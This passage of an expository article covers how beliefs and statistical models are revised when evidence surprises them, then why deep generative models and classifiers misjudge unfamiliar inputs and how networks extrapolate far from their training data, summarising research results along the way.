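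Weinstein criticises the rule on these grounds. Ortoleva derives it from standard assumptions about choice and a new one that rules out circular reactions. If learning A would make someone sure of B, learning B would make them sure of C, and learning C would make them sure of A, they must hold the same beliefs after learning any of the three. Weinstein adds that this assumption is so weak that, with suitable weights, the rule can reproduce almost any way of changing one's mind. The rule gives advice only to someone who has already chosen the weights and the threshold.

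### Possibilities nobody had conceived of

Every rule so far has chosen among possibilities that somebody had already described. *Reverse Bayesianism* (Becker, Melkonyan and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of Lehman Brothers, whose worst case for the housing market in 2005 was a temporary fall of 5% over three years. When something happens that nobody had described, the person using the rule has to add it to the possibilities.

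The economists Edi Karni and Marie-Louise Vierø proposed a rule for this, which they called *reverse Bayesianism*. Ordinary updating removes possibilities and scales up the rest. Their rule adds a possibility and scales down the rest, so that for any two old possibilities A and B:

new P(A) / new P(B) = old P(A) / old P(B)

After the first reading of 26 degrees, the owner thought a faulty thermometer was about ten times as probable as changed heating, at 91% to 9%. If a neighbour then mentions having had a bonfire beside the greenhouse, and the owner gives that explanation a probability of 40%, the faulty thermometer falls to about 55% and the changed heating to about 5%, which keeps the ratio at about ten to one. The rule does not determine what probability the new explanation should get.

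Becker and colleagues tested whether people follow the rule. In their first experiment, 344 participants watched 20 draws from an urn with 24 balls worth 80 tokens each and 36 worth 190, and estimated the chance of each prize. The experimenters then brought out a second urn, showed everyone a ball with a new prize of either 15 or 375 tokens, and emptied this urn into the first. Participants lowered their estimates for the two old prizes by between 7 and 14 percentage points on average, but the average ratio between them hardly changed. The change in the ratio was statistically significant, though very small, in one of the experiment's four versions, where participants had been told that new prizes might appear and the new prize was 375 tokens.

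In the second experiment, 174 participants drew coloured marbles from virtual urns and revised their estimates after every draw. The researchers had planned for 300 participants but fell short because of the COVID-19 pandemic. None of the nine comparisons of ratios before and after a new colour showed a significant change once the researchers corrected for the number of tests.

These results describe averages better than individuals. Only about one in five participants in the first experiment kept the ratio exactly constant, while the others moved it up or down by amounts that mostly cancelled out. In the second experiment, many left their old estimates unchanged, which an on-screen button made easy. The first experiment also made the right answer fairly obvious, since participants watched the new balls go in and knew that nobody had removed any old ones. *Revising beliefs in light of unforeseen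 events* (Becker, Melkonyan and colleagues, 2025), a later version of the work, adds a case in which the old arrangement might have been replaced altogether, and participants eventually gave up their old model for a completely different one.

That difference matters for a surprising input. Learning about the bonfire adds an explanation without affecting the other two, so the owner has no reason to change their relative odds. But if the owner learns that a new gardener has taken over, the old odds between thermostat settings of 20 and 22 may no longer apply.

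Piermont (2021), in *Unforeseen Evidence*, works out how much of an old belief to keep when discovering a new possibility also provides evidence. A patient thinks he has disease A with probability 1/2, or B or C with probability 1/4 each. His doctor tells him that C has two variants, which he had never heard of, and that his tests rule out the second. The odds between A and B should stay at two to one, because the news isn't evidence against either. C should become less probable relative to both, by an amount that depends on how the patient divides its original probability between the variants. If he divides it equally, the probabilities of A, B and C become 4/7, 2/7 and 1/7. Other divisions could put the probability of A anywhere from 1/2 to 2/3.

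The constraints nearly disappear if the new evidence cuts across all the old categories. Suppose the doctor instead tells the patient that he carries a gene he had never heard of, and that people with any of the three diseases may or may not carry it. The patient has no earlier belief about how the gene relates to each disease, so almost any new probabilities are consistent with his old ones, except that a disease he had already ruled out must keep probability zero. Piermont calls such a discovery a paradigm shift.

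### What switching costs

A standard Bayesian objection to changing beliefs in any way other than by Bayes' rule is that it leaves a person open to a *Dutch book*. This is a series of bets that are each fair by the person's beliefs at the time but together lose money whatever happens.

Suppose a woman believes that a coin is fair, but after five heads in a row she will switch to a model in which it lands heads 90% of the time. A bookmaker who knows this can offer her three bets:

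- Before the first toss, she sells him a ticket for $50 that pays $100 if the sixth toss is heads. They cancel the sale unless the first five tosses are all heads.
- Also before the first toss, she accepts a bet that wins her $38.75 if the first five tosses are all heads and costs her $1.25 if they aren't.
- After five heads, she buys the ticket back for $90.

If five heads come up, she loses $40 on the ticket and wins $38.75 on the other bet, for a net loss of $1.25. If they don't, she also loses $1.25.

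Her loss is $40 multiplied by 1/32, the probability she originally gave to five heads. Weinstein proves that the certain loss can never exceed the initial probability of ever switching multiplied by the most the person could win or lose on bets made after switching. If someone gives herself a 5% chance of ever switching and will risk no more than $100 afterwards, her certain loss is at most $5. If the woman waited for ten heads instead of five, the same bets would cost her about 4 cents. This kind of inconsistency can therefore be small, unlike a contradiction in logic, which makes every statement provable.

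This limit applies to the probability of *ever* switching during the whole run of data, calculated from the person's starting model. If the greenhouse owner switched whenever a minute's reading fell in the most extreme 1%, they would switch more than 5,000 times a year even if the model were correct. With a threshold of one in a billion, they would almost never switch away from a correct model.

People can't list every pattern that might someday make them switch models, so they may not know at the start how likely they are to abandon a correct one. Weinstein proposes planning each switch before the evidence for it arrives. After six alternating tosses, someone might suspect a pattern and plan to switch if the next seven tosses continue it. A fair coin would do that with probability 1/128, or 0.8%, which uses up part of a total allowance of, say, 5% for switching by mistake. The six tosses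 that raised the suspicion do not count towards confirming it. By this standard, a strange input that meets no condition set in advance is a reason to plan a test, but the switch must wait for more data.

The result limits inconsistency and says nothing about accuracy. Someone who switches rarely, and only by plan, could still switch to a worse model.

### Is replacing a model part of Bayesian statistics?

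Gelman and Shalizi see switching models as a normal part of Bayesian statistics, in which statisticians build a model, draw out its implications, check them against data and replace the model when it fails. Bayes' rule covers only inference within a model. They object that a purely Bayesian agent can learn only truths that are "already partially believed", whereas real statisticians keep thinking of models they had not considered before.

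In research on American voters, Gelman and his collaborators first assumed that income had the same effect on voting in every state. Graphs of the data against the fitted curves showed that this was wrong, so they let the effect vary. The new model showed that rich and poor voters differed far more in poor states such as Mississippi than in rich ones such as Connecticut. When they later added ethnic groups, this model failed too, and they expanded it again. They never calculated the probability that any of the models was true.

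Gelman and Shalizi have a technical reason for not calculating how probable one model is relative to another. Details of a prior that hardly affect the estimates within a model can greatly affect that probability. Suppose a rival greenhouse model says that the heating has moved to some unknown temperature within a 20-degree range. Widening that range to 2,000 degrees would barely change the temperature estimated from a day's readings, but it would make the rival about 100 times less probable. Ortoleva's rule and Bayesian averaging both depend on the rival's probability. Gelman and Shalizi prefer to build a larger model that includes both candidates as special cases.

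The strict Bayesian reply, which Gelman and Shalizi quote from Mark Schervish's 1995 textbook, is that a prior should already cover every model its owner is willing to consider. Anyone willing to consider another model should add it to the prior and recalculate the posterior. This view leaves no role for a test that rejects a model without naming an alternative. A catch-all entry doesn't meet the requirement, because nobody knows its likelihood. Gelman and Shalizi add that even if the likelihood were known, the entry could substantially change the other probabilities.

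Kruschke (2013), in *Posterior predictive checks can and should be Bayesian*, takes a position between the two, agreeing that analysts need checks to escape their first set of models but arguing that a check should end with Bayesian estimation of a larger model. He generated 50 data points from a gentle curve with some outliers and fitted a straight line with normal noise. The bend was visible in a plot, but a predictive check on a measure of curvature gave a p-value of 0.116, which is normally too high to reject the line. He then fitted a model that allowed a curve and heavy-tailed noise. It estimated the curvature at 0.23, with a 95% interval from 0.20 to 0.26, which clearly excluded a straight line. He also warns that an analyst who wants to reject a model can keep inventing discrepancies until one gives a small p-value. Morey, Romeijn and Rouder (2013), in *The humble Bayesian*, likewise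 accept Gelman and Shalizi's criticism of the usual account but defend model checking from a fully Bayesian perspective.

Kruschke's practical advice is similar to Gelman and Shalizi's: look for a misfit, then expand the model. They disagree mainly about whether a rejection means anything before there is an alternative. Gelman and Shalizi point out that by the early twentieth century physicists had enough anomalies to know that Newtonian physics was in serious trouble, even before they had relativity or quantum mechanics. Their view seems right when a large body of evidence conflicts with the model. Kruschke's warning applies better to a single borderline p-value, which could have many causes.

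Schervish's advice is sound, but it only helps someone who has already thought of another model. In Kruschke's example, the crucial step was noticing the bend. He suggests that the mind may contain a vast library of patterns, each with a prior probability, in which case noticing one could be Bayesian inference. He doesn't claim this is how perception works, and a statistical program would have no such library unless somebody built one.

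### When there is no list of alternatives

A program might control the greenhouse heating with a bell curve as its only model. After a reading of 30 degrees, a strict Bayesian would say to enlarge the prior, but the program has no other model to add. Ortoleva's rule does not help either, because the only model on the list fails the test and is then the only one available to choose. Reverse Bayesianism could make room for a new explanation, but somebody would first have to discover it.

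The program can follow only half of Gelman and Shalizi's advice. It can check the bell curve, because a predictive check doesn't require a rival model, but finding out what went wrong takes someone who knows about thermostats, thermometers and fires. The program should therefore be able to stop relying on the bell curve before anyone has a replacement. Its designers can set the alarm threshold in advance, low enough that false alarms are rare over the program's lifetime, and give it a reserve distribution to use after an alarm.

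The reserve could spread its probability evenly from −10 to 50 degrees, so that neither a fire nor a hard frost would be almost impossible under it, even if the designers had thought of neither. The owner could also keep the bell curve for some purposes. Gelman and Shalizi ask only that a model resemble the source of the data closely enough in the respects that matter, and one alarming morning would hardly affect an estimate of last year's heating bill.

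Until somebody finds the cause, however, the program's forecasts will be very vague. The range with a 95% chance of containing the next reading was about 4 degrees wide under the bell curve, but would have to be 57 degrees wide under the reserve.

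## Why networks misjudge which inputs are unfamiliar

The greenhouse program's alarm depends on the bell curve giving strange readings a very low probability. This works for a single temperature, but the same approach can fail with networks that learn distributions over photographs, which consist of thousands of numbers. Such a network may give a higher density to a kind of picture absent from its training data than to the kind it was trained on, and then no alarm goes off.

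### House numbers in a model of animals and vehicles

In 1994 Christopher Bishop suggested pairing a classifier with a second model that learns the density of the inputs, and refusing to classify any input with a low density. *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?* (Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues, 2018) tried this with *deep generative models*, networks that learn a distribution over whole inputs and can draw new ones from it. Its main model was Glow, which converts an image by reversible steps into a point under a standard bell curve, giving the image an exact density.

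They trained one copy of Glow on CIFAR-10, small colour photographs of animals and vehicles, and another on FashionMNIST, small grey pictures of clothes. They tested the first on photographs of house numbers (SVHN) and the second on handwritten digits (MNIST). The table gives the average surprisal in bits per pixel value. Lower surprisal means higher density, which researchers in this field call *likelihood*.

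| Glow trained on | New images from the same collection | Images from the unfamiliar collection |
|---|---|---|
| Animals and vehicles | 3.46 | 2.39 (house numbers) |
| Clothes | 2.96 | 1.83 (handwritten digits) |

A CIFAR-10 image has 32 × 32 pixels with three colour values each, or 3,072 numbers, so the gap adds up to about 3,300 bits. The model therefore assigned a typical image of a house number more than 10⁹⁹⁰ times the density of a typical new photograph of an animal or vehicle.

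Two other kinds of generative model gave the same result, as did a copy of Glow trained on celebrity faces and tested on house numbers. Averaging five copies of Glow made almost no difference, and stopping the training early would not have helped, because house numbers had the higher likelihood throughout. The effect did not work in reverse, since a model trained on house numbers gave a lower likelihood to animals and vehicles. Images of a single colour had the highest likelihoods, at 0.59 bits per number for the CIFAR-10 model.

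### Density and volume in 1,000 dimensions

The CIFAR-10 model never generated anything that looked like a house number, even though it gave house numbers such a high density. A simpler distribution shows how this can happen. Take 1,000 independent numbers from a bell curve with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and treat them as the coordinates of a point x. The natural logarithm of the density is

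log p(x) = constant − (squared distance of x from the centre) / 2

Each coordinate contributes 1 on average to the squared distance from the centre, so a typical point has a squared distance of about 1,000 and lies about 31.6 from it. The log density is therefore about 500 *nats* higher at the centre than at a typical point (a nat is the unit of surprisal in natural logarithms, about 1.44 bits), which makes the density about 10²¹⁷ times as high.

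Yet almost no draw lands near the centre, because the region there has so little volume. The greenhouse display almost never shows 20.0 all day for the same reason. The volume of a ball in 1,000 dimensions grows with the 1,000th power of its radius, so halving the radius divides the volume by 2¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰¹. The chance that a draw lands within half the typical distance from the centre is less than one in 10¹³⁸.

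An unfamiliar input can get a higher density than typical draws without lying at the exact centre. Suppose another source produces 1,000 numbers with the same mean but half the variance. Its points have a squared distance from the centre of about 500, so the model gives them a log density about 250 nats higher than its own typical draws. If we fit a model to the narrower source instead, points from the wider one score about 500 nats lower than typical draws, which matches the one-way effect in the experiments.

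Nalisnick and colleagues found that house numbers and CIFAR-10 photographs have similar average pixel values, but house numbers vary less around them. For a simplified version of Glow, they showed with an approximation that this lower variance should give house numbers a higher likelihood than the photographs, whatever the network's weights. They concluded that the house numbers "sit inside" the distribution of the photographs. When they faded the images towards grey, which reduces their variance, the likelihood rose. The approximation is crude, as they acknowledge, but it also predicted the order of likelihoods for a model trained on ImageNet, a larger and more varied collection of photographs.

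Their figures also give a rough estimate of how often the CIFAR-10 model would draw a house number. A copy of Glow trained on house numbers gave them about 6,300 bits each, which suggests there are at most about 2⁶³⁰⁰ typical ones. The CIFAR-10 model gave each a probability of around 2⁻⁷³⁰⁰, so their combined probability is at most about 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰, or one in 10³⁰⁰. Each typical photograph of an animal or vehicle is much less probable, but there are so many more of these photographs that together they have nearly all of the probability.

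### Testing for typicality

Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2019), in *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality*, turned the comparison with typical surprisal into a test for a batch of one or more inputs:

1. Compute the model's average surprisal on its training data.
2. Compute the average surprisal of the new batch, and take the absolute difference between the two averages.
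3. Draw many batches of the same size from ordinary data held back from training, and find a difference that only 1% of them exceed.
4. Flag the new batch if its difference is larger than that.

In the 1,000-dimensional example, this would work even for a single point. Surprisal has a standard deviation of about 22 nats across draws, and the surprisal of a point at the centre is more than 20 standard deviations from the average.

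The test had more difficulty with real images. When Glow was trained on CIFAR-10, the test flagged 42% of pairs of house-number images and all batches of ten. When Glow was trained on ImageNet, the test flagged 2% of pairs of CIFAR-10 images and 74% of batches of 25. The need for batches limits the test's use, because a program that receives one strange photograph usually can't wait for more from the same source.

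Larger batches did not always help. A PixelCNN, a network that predicts an image one pixel at a time, was trained on pictures of clothes and gave pictures of letters almost the same range of likelihoods as clothes. At every batch size in the main results, the test flagged about 1% of batches of letters, no more often than it flagged clothes. The test had the same trouble with CIFAR-10 images when Glow was trained on celebrity faces. It uses only the total surprisal, which can be the same for a frog and a face for entirely different reasons.

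### Background and the likelihood ratio

Most of that total may have little to do with what an image shows. In *Likelihood Ratios for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Ren, Liu and colleagues (2019) describe this problem in bacterial DNA. They wanted a classifier of known bacteria to recognise when a sequence came from unknown bacteria, because an estimated 60% to 80% of sequences belong to bacteria that nobody has identified. They trained a generative model on known bacteria and scored it by AUROC, the probability that a detector rates a randomly chosen familiar input as more familiar than a randomly chosen unfamiliar one. The model's likelihood scored only 0.626, on a scale where guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect detector scores 1.

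The likelihood depended heavily on the proportion of the letters G and C in a sequence. This proportion ranges from 16.5% to 75% across bacteria, and an unknown species can easily have the same proportion as a known one. In pictures of clothes and digits, the likelihood depended similarly on the share of black pixels. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2020), in *Why Normalizing Flows Fail to Detect Out-of-Distribution Data*, found that models like Glow learn local correlations between pixels that are not specific to the training images. Neighbouring pixels tend to match in nearly any picture, especially a smooth one such as a digit on a plain background.

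Ren and colleagues removed this influence by training a second model on damaged copies of the data, with typically 10% to 20% of the letters or pixel values replaced at random. The damage destroys meaningful patterns but leaves general background statistics mostly intact. The score for an input is then

log [ p(x | main model) / p(x | background model) ]

The log-likelihood ratio between the model and a background model cancels out whatever both predict equally well. It is the logarithm of a Bayes factor comparing the two models. In a test of telling clothes from unfamiliar handwritten digits, using this ratio instead of the likelihood raised the AUROC from 0.091 to 0.996. An AUROC of 0.091 means that the digit had the higher likelihood in about 91% of pairs.

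The correction works better in some cases than in others. *Out-of-distribution Detection via Frequency-regularized Generative Models* (2022) reports AUROCs for a variational autoencoder trained on the same pictures of clothes. The last column shows results for input complexity, a method that uses a general-purpose image compressor as the rival model.

| Unfamiliar images | Likelihood alone | Likelihood ratio | Input complexity |
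|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 0.165 | 0.864 | 0.932 |
| Japanese characters | 0.630 | 0.967 | 0.629 |
| House numbers | 0.998 | 0.546 | 0.999 |
| Photographs of scenes | 1.000 | 0.991 | 0.508 |
| Random noise | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.490 |

The likelihood ratio fixed the failure on digits but made house numbers nearly impossible to detect, although the plain likelihood had detected them almost perfectly. Presumably the background had made them detectable, and the ratio cancelled it. Input complexity did no better than guessing on scenes and noise. The paper's own method averaged 0.976 over eight collections, but input complexity did better on digits.

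Ren and colleagues also chose the amount of damage using a small set of unfamiliar inputs, such as pictures of letters when the final test was on digits. When they had no real examples, they could use simulated ones. Either way, whoever builds the background model is guessing what unfamiliar inputs will look like.

### Would a perfect model do better?

All of these results come from models with errors in them, so it is natural to hope that a better model would solve the problem. Le Lan and Dinh argue that it would not. Replacing temperatures with percentiles made every density equal, and other changes of scale can reverse the ranking. If f is a reversible change of scale, then in one dimension

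density of f(x) on the new scale = density of x on the old scale / |f′(x)|

Changing the scale from x to f(x) divides the density at x by |f′(x)|, the number of new units per old unit, which is 1.8 when converting Celsius to Fahrenheit. On the greenhouse thermometer, the density is about 0.40 per degree at 20 degrees and 0.0000015 at 25. Suppose a new scale has ten units per degree near 20, but only a millionth of a unit per degree near 25. The densities become 0.04 and 1.5, so the unusual reading of 25 degrees now has the higher density, although we can still convert every reading back exactly. Le Lan and Dinh prove that, for any continuous distribution with a positive density, a suitable change of scale can give the points nearly any densities we like. In two or more dimensions, a rearrangement can even swap the densities of an ordinary point and an anomalous one while leaving the overall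 distribution the same.

Nobody would record temperatures on such a scale, but the pixel values in an image file are also one convention among many. In one of their examples, nearly all pixels are shades of black spread over a range of colours, about one in 1,000 is white, and one in 10,000 is a particular dark grey. The white pixels stand out to a person, but they span a range of colours a thousandth the size of the black pixels' range, so the two have the same density. Even a detector using the exact density would flag only the dark grey pixels, which are hard to tell from black by eye.

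A ratio of two densities doesn't depend on the scale used to measure the input, because changing the scale multiplies both densities by the same factor, but someone still has to supply the second density.

Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath (2021), in *Understanding Failures in Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Generative Models*, reply that the failures come from errors in the learned models. They think it reasonable to assume that sampling from the true CIFAR-10 distribution would never produce a house number. If so, the true density of a house number is zero, and no change of scale can raise it above the density of a real CIFAR-10 image. A perfect model would then detect every house number, so a model that gives them a high density must be wrong.

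They also explain how such a large error could go unnoticed. Suppose there are a million genuine images, all equally probable, and 10,000 foreign ones. A model takes 1% of the probability from each genuine image and shares it equally among the foreign ones. Each foreign image now has a probability of 10⁻⁶, slightly more than the 0.99 × 10⁻⁶ of each genuine one. But the average surprisal of genuine images has risen by only 0.01 nats, from about 13.82 to 13.83, and only one in 100 images the model generates is foreign. If there were only 100 foreign images, misplacing 0.01% of the probability would be enough to make each one more probable than a genuine image. Smooth pictures are much rarer than textured ones among all possible arrangements of pixels, so house numbers could easily be such a small set.

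On this view, typicality tests work because they happen to compensate for the model's errors. Zhang and colleagues consider the typical set an arbitrary standard. If a coin lands heads 75% of the time, the typical sequences of 100 tosses have about 75 heads, so the all-heads sequence is excluded. But if we replaced one typical sequence with the all-heads sequence, the set would be the same size and slightly more probable. The typical set also contains no information about other possible sources of the tosses, such as a two-headed coin.

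In *Further Analysis of Outlier Detection with Deep Generative Models*, Wang, Dai and colleagues (2020) transform ordinary images into sequences that look like white noise, then flag any input whose sequence does not. They take the test's success as a sign that a model can fail likelihood tests without being badly calibrated. Le Lan and Dinh doubt that the true distributions are completely separate. If a camera adds even slight Gaussian noise, every image has positive density under both distributions, and the argument that relies on zero density no longer applies.

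Nobody can observe whether the true density of a house-number image is zero or just very small, so data may never settle this disagreement. But there is some direct evidence of error in the models. Zhang and colleagues trained a PixelCNN to assign lower density to a chosen set of unfamiliar images, and it still gave high likelihoods to ordinary ones. Kirichenko and colleagues had earlier done the same with a Glow-type model. These networks can therefore represent distributions without the error, but ordinary training does not find those distributions.

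Both sides agree that a detector needs some assumption about what it should detect. Zhang and colleagues prove that for any test of a single input, there is an unfamiliar distribution on which the test does no better than guessing. In one example, familiar points form a round cloud, and a second source moves each point onto a single diagonal line while keeping its distance from the centre. This doesn't change the point's density under the original distribution, so a test based on density can't distinguish the two sources.

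### Detectors built on classifiers

Many engineers skip the generative model and look for signs of unfamiliarity inside the classifier they already have. A classifier computes a list of numbers called *features* from an image and uses them to score each label. Some detectors flag an image if its features lie far from those of every class in the training data. Others flag it if the classifier gives no label a high probability.

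*Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu et al., 2025) argues that neither quantity shows whether an input came from another distribution. Training rewards a classifier for learning whatever separates its own classes. A network that distinguishes cats from dogs may confidently label an aeroplane a cat if the aeroplane has some feature that cats have and dogs lack.

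In one experiment, a network learned to classify aeroplanes, cats and trucks with 95% accuracy and was then shown dogs. Its training had not required it to distinguish dogs from cats, so the features it computed for dogs overlapped almost entirely with those for cats. A standard detector based on feature distance scored an AUROC of 0.537, barely better than guessing.

Even when a network's features distinguish unfamiliar inputs from familiar ones, a detector may be unable to pick out the features that matter. Li and colleagues took networks trained on ImageNet and kept only the directions in feature space that best distinguished a particular unfamiliar collection from familiar inputs. This raised the detector's AUROC by more than 10 percentage points on average. But directions chosen for one collection made detection worse on others, and in real use there would be no examples of the unfamiliar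 inputs to guide the choice.

A network's uncertainty about the label is a misleading sign of unfamiliarity, because the network can be unsure about familiar inputs and confident about unfamiliar ones. Many ImageNet photographs contain several objects, so a network is rightly unsure which label to give, even though the photographs come from the training distribution. Detectors separated these photographs from unfamiliar images with an AUROC of only about 0.6. They also did little better than guessing on images of striped textures, because the networks were as sure of their labels as they were for ordinary images. Li and colleagues then tested 14 networks with the threshold set so that 95% of ordinary images passed. On average, more than 60% of unfamiliar images also passed. With a network trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another, more than 90% of the examples from two other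 text collections passed.

### Scale, ensembles and outlier training

Li and colleagues also tested the usual remedies of larger networks and more training data, which together improved detection, but slowly. To estimate the best that any detector could do with a network's features, they trained a simple classifier on the features of both familiar and unfamiliar images. Even for a very large network trained on images from across the internet, this classifier had an error of more than 5% on a difficult collection. They call this error irreducible, which is a little too strong, since a more flexible classifier might do better with the same features. But working detectors, which aren't trained on unfamiliar examples, did even worse than the simple classifier.

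Ensembles and Bayesian networks measure how much plausible versions of a model disagree. Li and colleagues object that this disagreement shrinks as ordinary data accumulate, even though unfamiliar inputs remain just as possible. In their experiment on aeroplanes, dogs and trucks, adding training data narrowed the posterior and made unfamiliar inputs harder to detect, until detection was about as poor as with a single set of weights.

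That experiment treated only the network's last layer as uncertain, and data can determine one layer's weights fairly quickly. *Calibrating your confidence requires thinking of all the ways you could be wrong*, a doctoral thesis from November (Miani, 2026), uses the much greater freedom in the weights of a whole network. In a large network, many combinations of weight changes barely affect the outputs on the training data. Miani's method makes only those changes and measures how much the output for a new input varies. The thesis reports state-of-the-art out-of-distribution detection for large models, and finds that larger models and datasets reduce miscalibrated confidence but don't eliminate it. More data of the same kind won't necessarily remove the disagreement between the altered versions of the network. But the method still measures disagreement about the output, so the aeroplane will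 look familiar if every version calls it a cat.

In *outlier exposure*, engineers add unfamiliar images to the training data and train the classifier to be unsure about them. This improved detection on most collections of new objects, but not on handwritten digits, which looked nothing like the added images. It also lowered accuracy on ordinary images, and by more than 10% on familiar objects shown in an altered form. A classifier trained to be unsure about anything unusual gets worse at recognising a truck in fog, which a self-driving car should still be able to do.

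Adding a label for "anything else" had a similar limit. Li and colleagues trained a network to recognise keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as examples of "anything else". It correctly gave that label to bottles and cans, which resemble cups, but did poorly on hamsters and mice, which are more like porcupines.

Kazanskii and Kasianov (2025), in *Prior Distribution and Model Confidence*, get better features from a separate network. They accept a classifier's prediction only if enough of its training images lie close to the new image in that network's feature space. For one classifier with an accuracy of about 70%, the best network's features achieved 45% of the greatest possible gain in accuracy, averaged over different proportions of predictions kept. A weaker network's features achieved 19%. Their goal is partly different because they want to discard predictions that are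 likely to be wrong, and distance can help with that even if it doesn't show where an image came from.

### Why a better density model can be a worse detector

Li and colleagues think generative models are no more principled than classifiers as detectors. By Bayes' rule, the odds that an input x is unfamiliar are

prior odds × p(x | unfamiliar) / p(x | familiar)

The best test for unfamiliar inputs divides an input's probability under the unfamiliar distribution by its probability under the familiar one, and a generative model supplies only the denominator. Suppose a greenhouse's familiar temperature readings come from a thermostat at 20 degrees and its unfamiliar ones from a thermostat at 22, both with a standard deviation of 1. A perfect model of the familiar readings ranks new ones by their distance from 20, which gives an AUROC of 0.86. It wrongly flags some cold readings as unfamiliar,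 though a thermostat at 22 hardly ever produces them. A bell curve centred on −1,000 fits the familiar readings very badly, but it ranks hotter readings as less familiar and scores 0.92, the best possible result.

The same conflict appeared in larger models. Li and colleagues fitted a mixture of bell curves to image features. When they made the fit worse by replacing the measured spreads with a standard one, detection steadily improved. Generative models of celebrity faces that assigned a higher likelihood to new faces were not consistently better at detecting CIFAR-10 images. A modern diffusion model, the kind of network behind many image generators, also failed badly at detection when Li and colleagues used its training error as the score.

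Li and colleagues recommend methods that estimate directly whether an input comes from a different distribution. This is feasible when engineers can collect representative examples of what might go wrong, such as images from a known type of faulty camera. But they concede that for self-driving cars, each unfamiliar situation may differ from the last. The missing p(x | unfamiliar) is then the likelihood of "something else", which the greenhouse owner could not supply either.

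## What a network predicts far from its training data

Detectors miss some unfamiliar inputs, and many systems have no detector. In both cases, the network predicts as it would for any other input. Two results about these predictions seem to conflict. According to a theorem, confidence approaches 100% as an input moves away from the training data, but in experiments, predictions have often drifted towards a cautious average.

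### Confidence along a ray

Suppose a classifier has to decide from a single reading x whether a greenhouse thermostat is set to 20 or 22 degrees. If the two settings are equally common and readings scatter around each with a standard deviation of 1, the best classifier computes a score of 2(x − 21) and converts it to a probability:

P(22 | x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−2(x − 21)))

This is the same answer Bayes' rule gave earlier for these two settings, and the probability is already 99.97% at a reading of 25. The score is linear in x, so it keeps growing as the reading rises, and the classifier can only choose between the two settings. If the thermometer sends 9,999 whenever it has no reading, the classifier will give a probability of almost exactly 100% that the thermostat is at 22.

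Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, proved that a large family of networks behaves the same way. A ReLU unit outputs its input if that is positive and zero otherwise. As long as the same units stay active, the network reduces to a linear formula. The input space therefore divides into a finite number of flat-sided regions, each with its own formula.

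Multiplying an input by a growing number α moves it outwards along a ray. The regions are convex, so a straight line cannot leave one and come back to it, and the ray must eventually enter a last region and stay there. In that region, each class's score changes linearly with α, and the class whose score has the largest slope leads the others by a growing margin. The network turns scores into probabilities by exponentiating them and dividing by the total, so that class's probability tends to 1.

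The theorem covers almost every ray, except those on which two classes tie for the steepest line. It also assumes that no two classes have the same slopes throughout a region, and Hein and colleagues think this is very unlikely to fail in a normally trained network. Dividing all the scores by a constant, a common remedy for overconfidence, only increases the distance at which the network reaches a given level of confidence.

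In a radial basis function network, by contrast, each unit measures how close the input is to one training example, and its output fades to zero with distance. Far from all the examples, every class has nearly the same score, so the probabilities are nearly equal.

To test the theorem, Hein and colleagues multiplied the pixel values of random noise images by increasing factors until a network was 99.9% confident. The median factor was 1.5 for a network trained on handwritten digits, 8.1 for one trained on CIFAR-10's animals and vehicles, and 28.1 for one trained on house numbers. Most of the resulting images were invalid, because pixel values have to lie between 0 and 1. But after the researchers reduced every value above 1 to 1, the networks were still more than 95% confident on at least 98% of the images. For house numbers, a typical image was then almost entirely white, because multiplying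 random values by 28 pushes about 96% of them past the maximum.

### Drift towards the best constant guess

The same networks were less confident on more ordinary unfamiliar images. The table shows the average probability that two of them gave to their top label. Both had ten labels, so a network that spread its probability evenly would give each label 10%.

| Test images | Network trained on digits | Network trained on animals and vehicles |
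|---|---|---|
| New images of the familiar kind | 99% | 95% |
| Clothes (left), house numbers (right) | 65% | 80% |
| Smoothed noise | 46% | 83% |
| Noise altered to raise confidence | 100% | 100% |

*Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably* (Kang, Setlur and colleagues, 2023) describes the fall in confidence as part of a general pattern. As inputs become less familiar, a network's outputs tend to approach the *optimal constant solution*, the best prediction it could make without using the input. For a classifier, this is the frequency of each label in the training data. For a network that predicts a number and its uncertainty, it is a bell curve with the mean and spread of the training labels.

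"Deep Neural Networks Tend to Extrapolate Predictably" reports experiments in which networks were trained on eight datasets and tested on altered or different data, including corrupted photographs, sketches of familiar objects, furniture in new artistic styles, skin lesions from patients in another country, blurred faces, and Amazon reviews by new customers. The size of each shift was measured by how easily a small classifier could tell the new data from the training data. The larger the shift, the closer the main network's predictions usually were to the constant guess, which is the single prediction that minimizes average loss on the training data. This held for three loss functions and for both image and text networks.

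The evidence from Amazon reviews is weaker than the rest. To make the shift larger, Kang and colleagues kept only the new reviews that the network had misclassified. Classifiers' predictions tend to be less confident on examples they get wrong, so this selection would probably bring the predictions closer to the constant guess even without a shift.

Kang and colleagues explain that the signal from an unfamiliar input fades as it passes through the network. Each layer multiplies a list of features by a matrix of weights, and after training, these matrices respond strongly to only a few combinations of features. Unfamiliar inputs produce those combinations less than familiar ones do, so the length, or *norm*, of their feature lists shrinks from layer to layer. This leaves the biases, which are constants that each layer adds regardless of the input. When the researchers set the features in a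 late layer to zero and let only the biases through, the output was close to the constant guess.

They also analysed a simplified network whose only bias is in the last layer. Training sets this bias in proportion to the sum of the labels (+1 or −1) of the examples nearest the decision boundary. The bias therefore matches the constant guess only if those labels are representative of the whole training set.

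Kang and colleagues found two exceptions to this drift. When they altered images of digits to mislead a network, the features grew and the predictions moved away from the constant guess. The other exception involved a network that estimated people's ages from photographs. Blurring the faces brought its estimates closer to the average, but adding random bright and dark pixels enlarged the features and raised the estimated ages. They suspect that the network had learned to treat uneven texture as wrinkles.

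### Direction and length

The two results are compatible because Hein and colleagues' theorem lets the input values grow without limit, while Kang and colleagues' theory assumes inputs of limited length. In a ReLU network without biases, multiplying the input by a positive number α multiplies every score by α. If an unfamiliar picture gets only a twentieth of the usual signal through the network, multiplying its pixel values by 20 restores the full signal.

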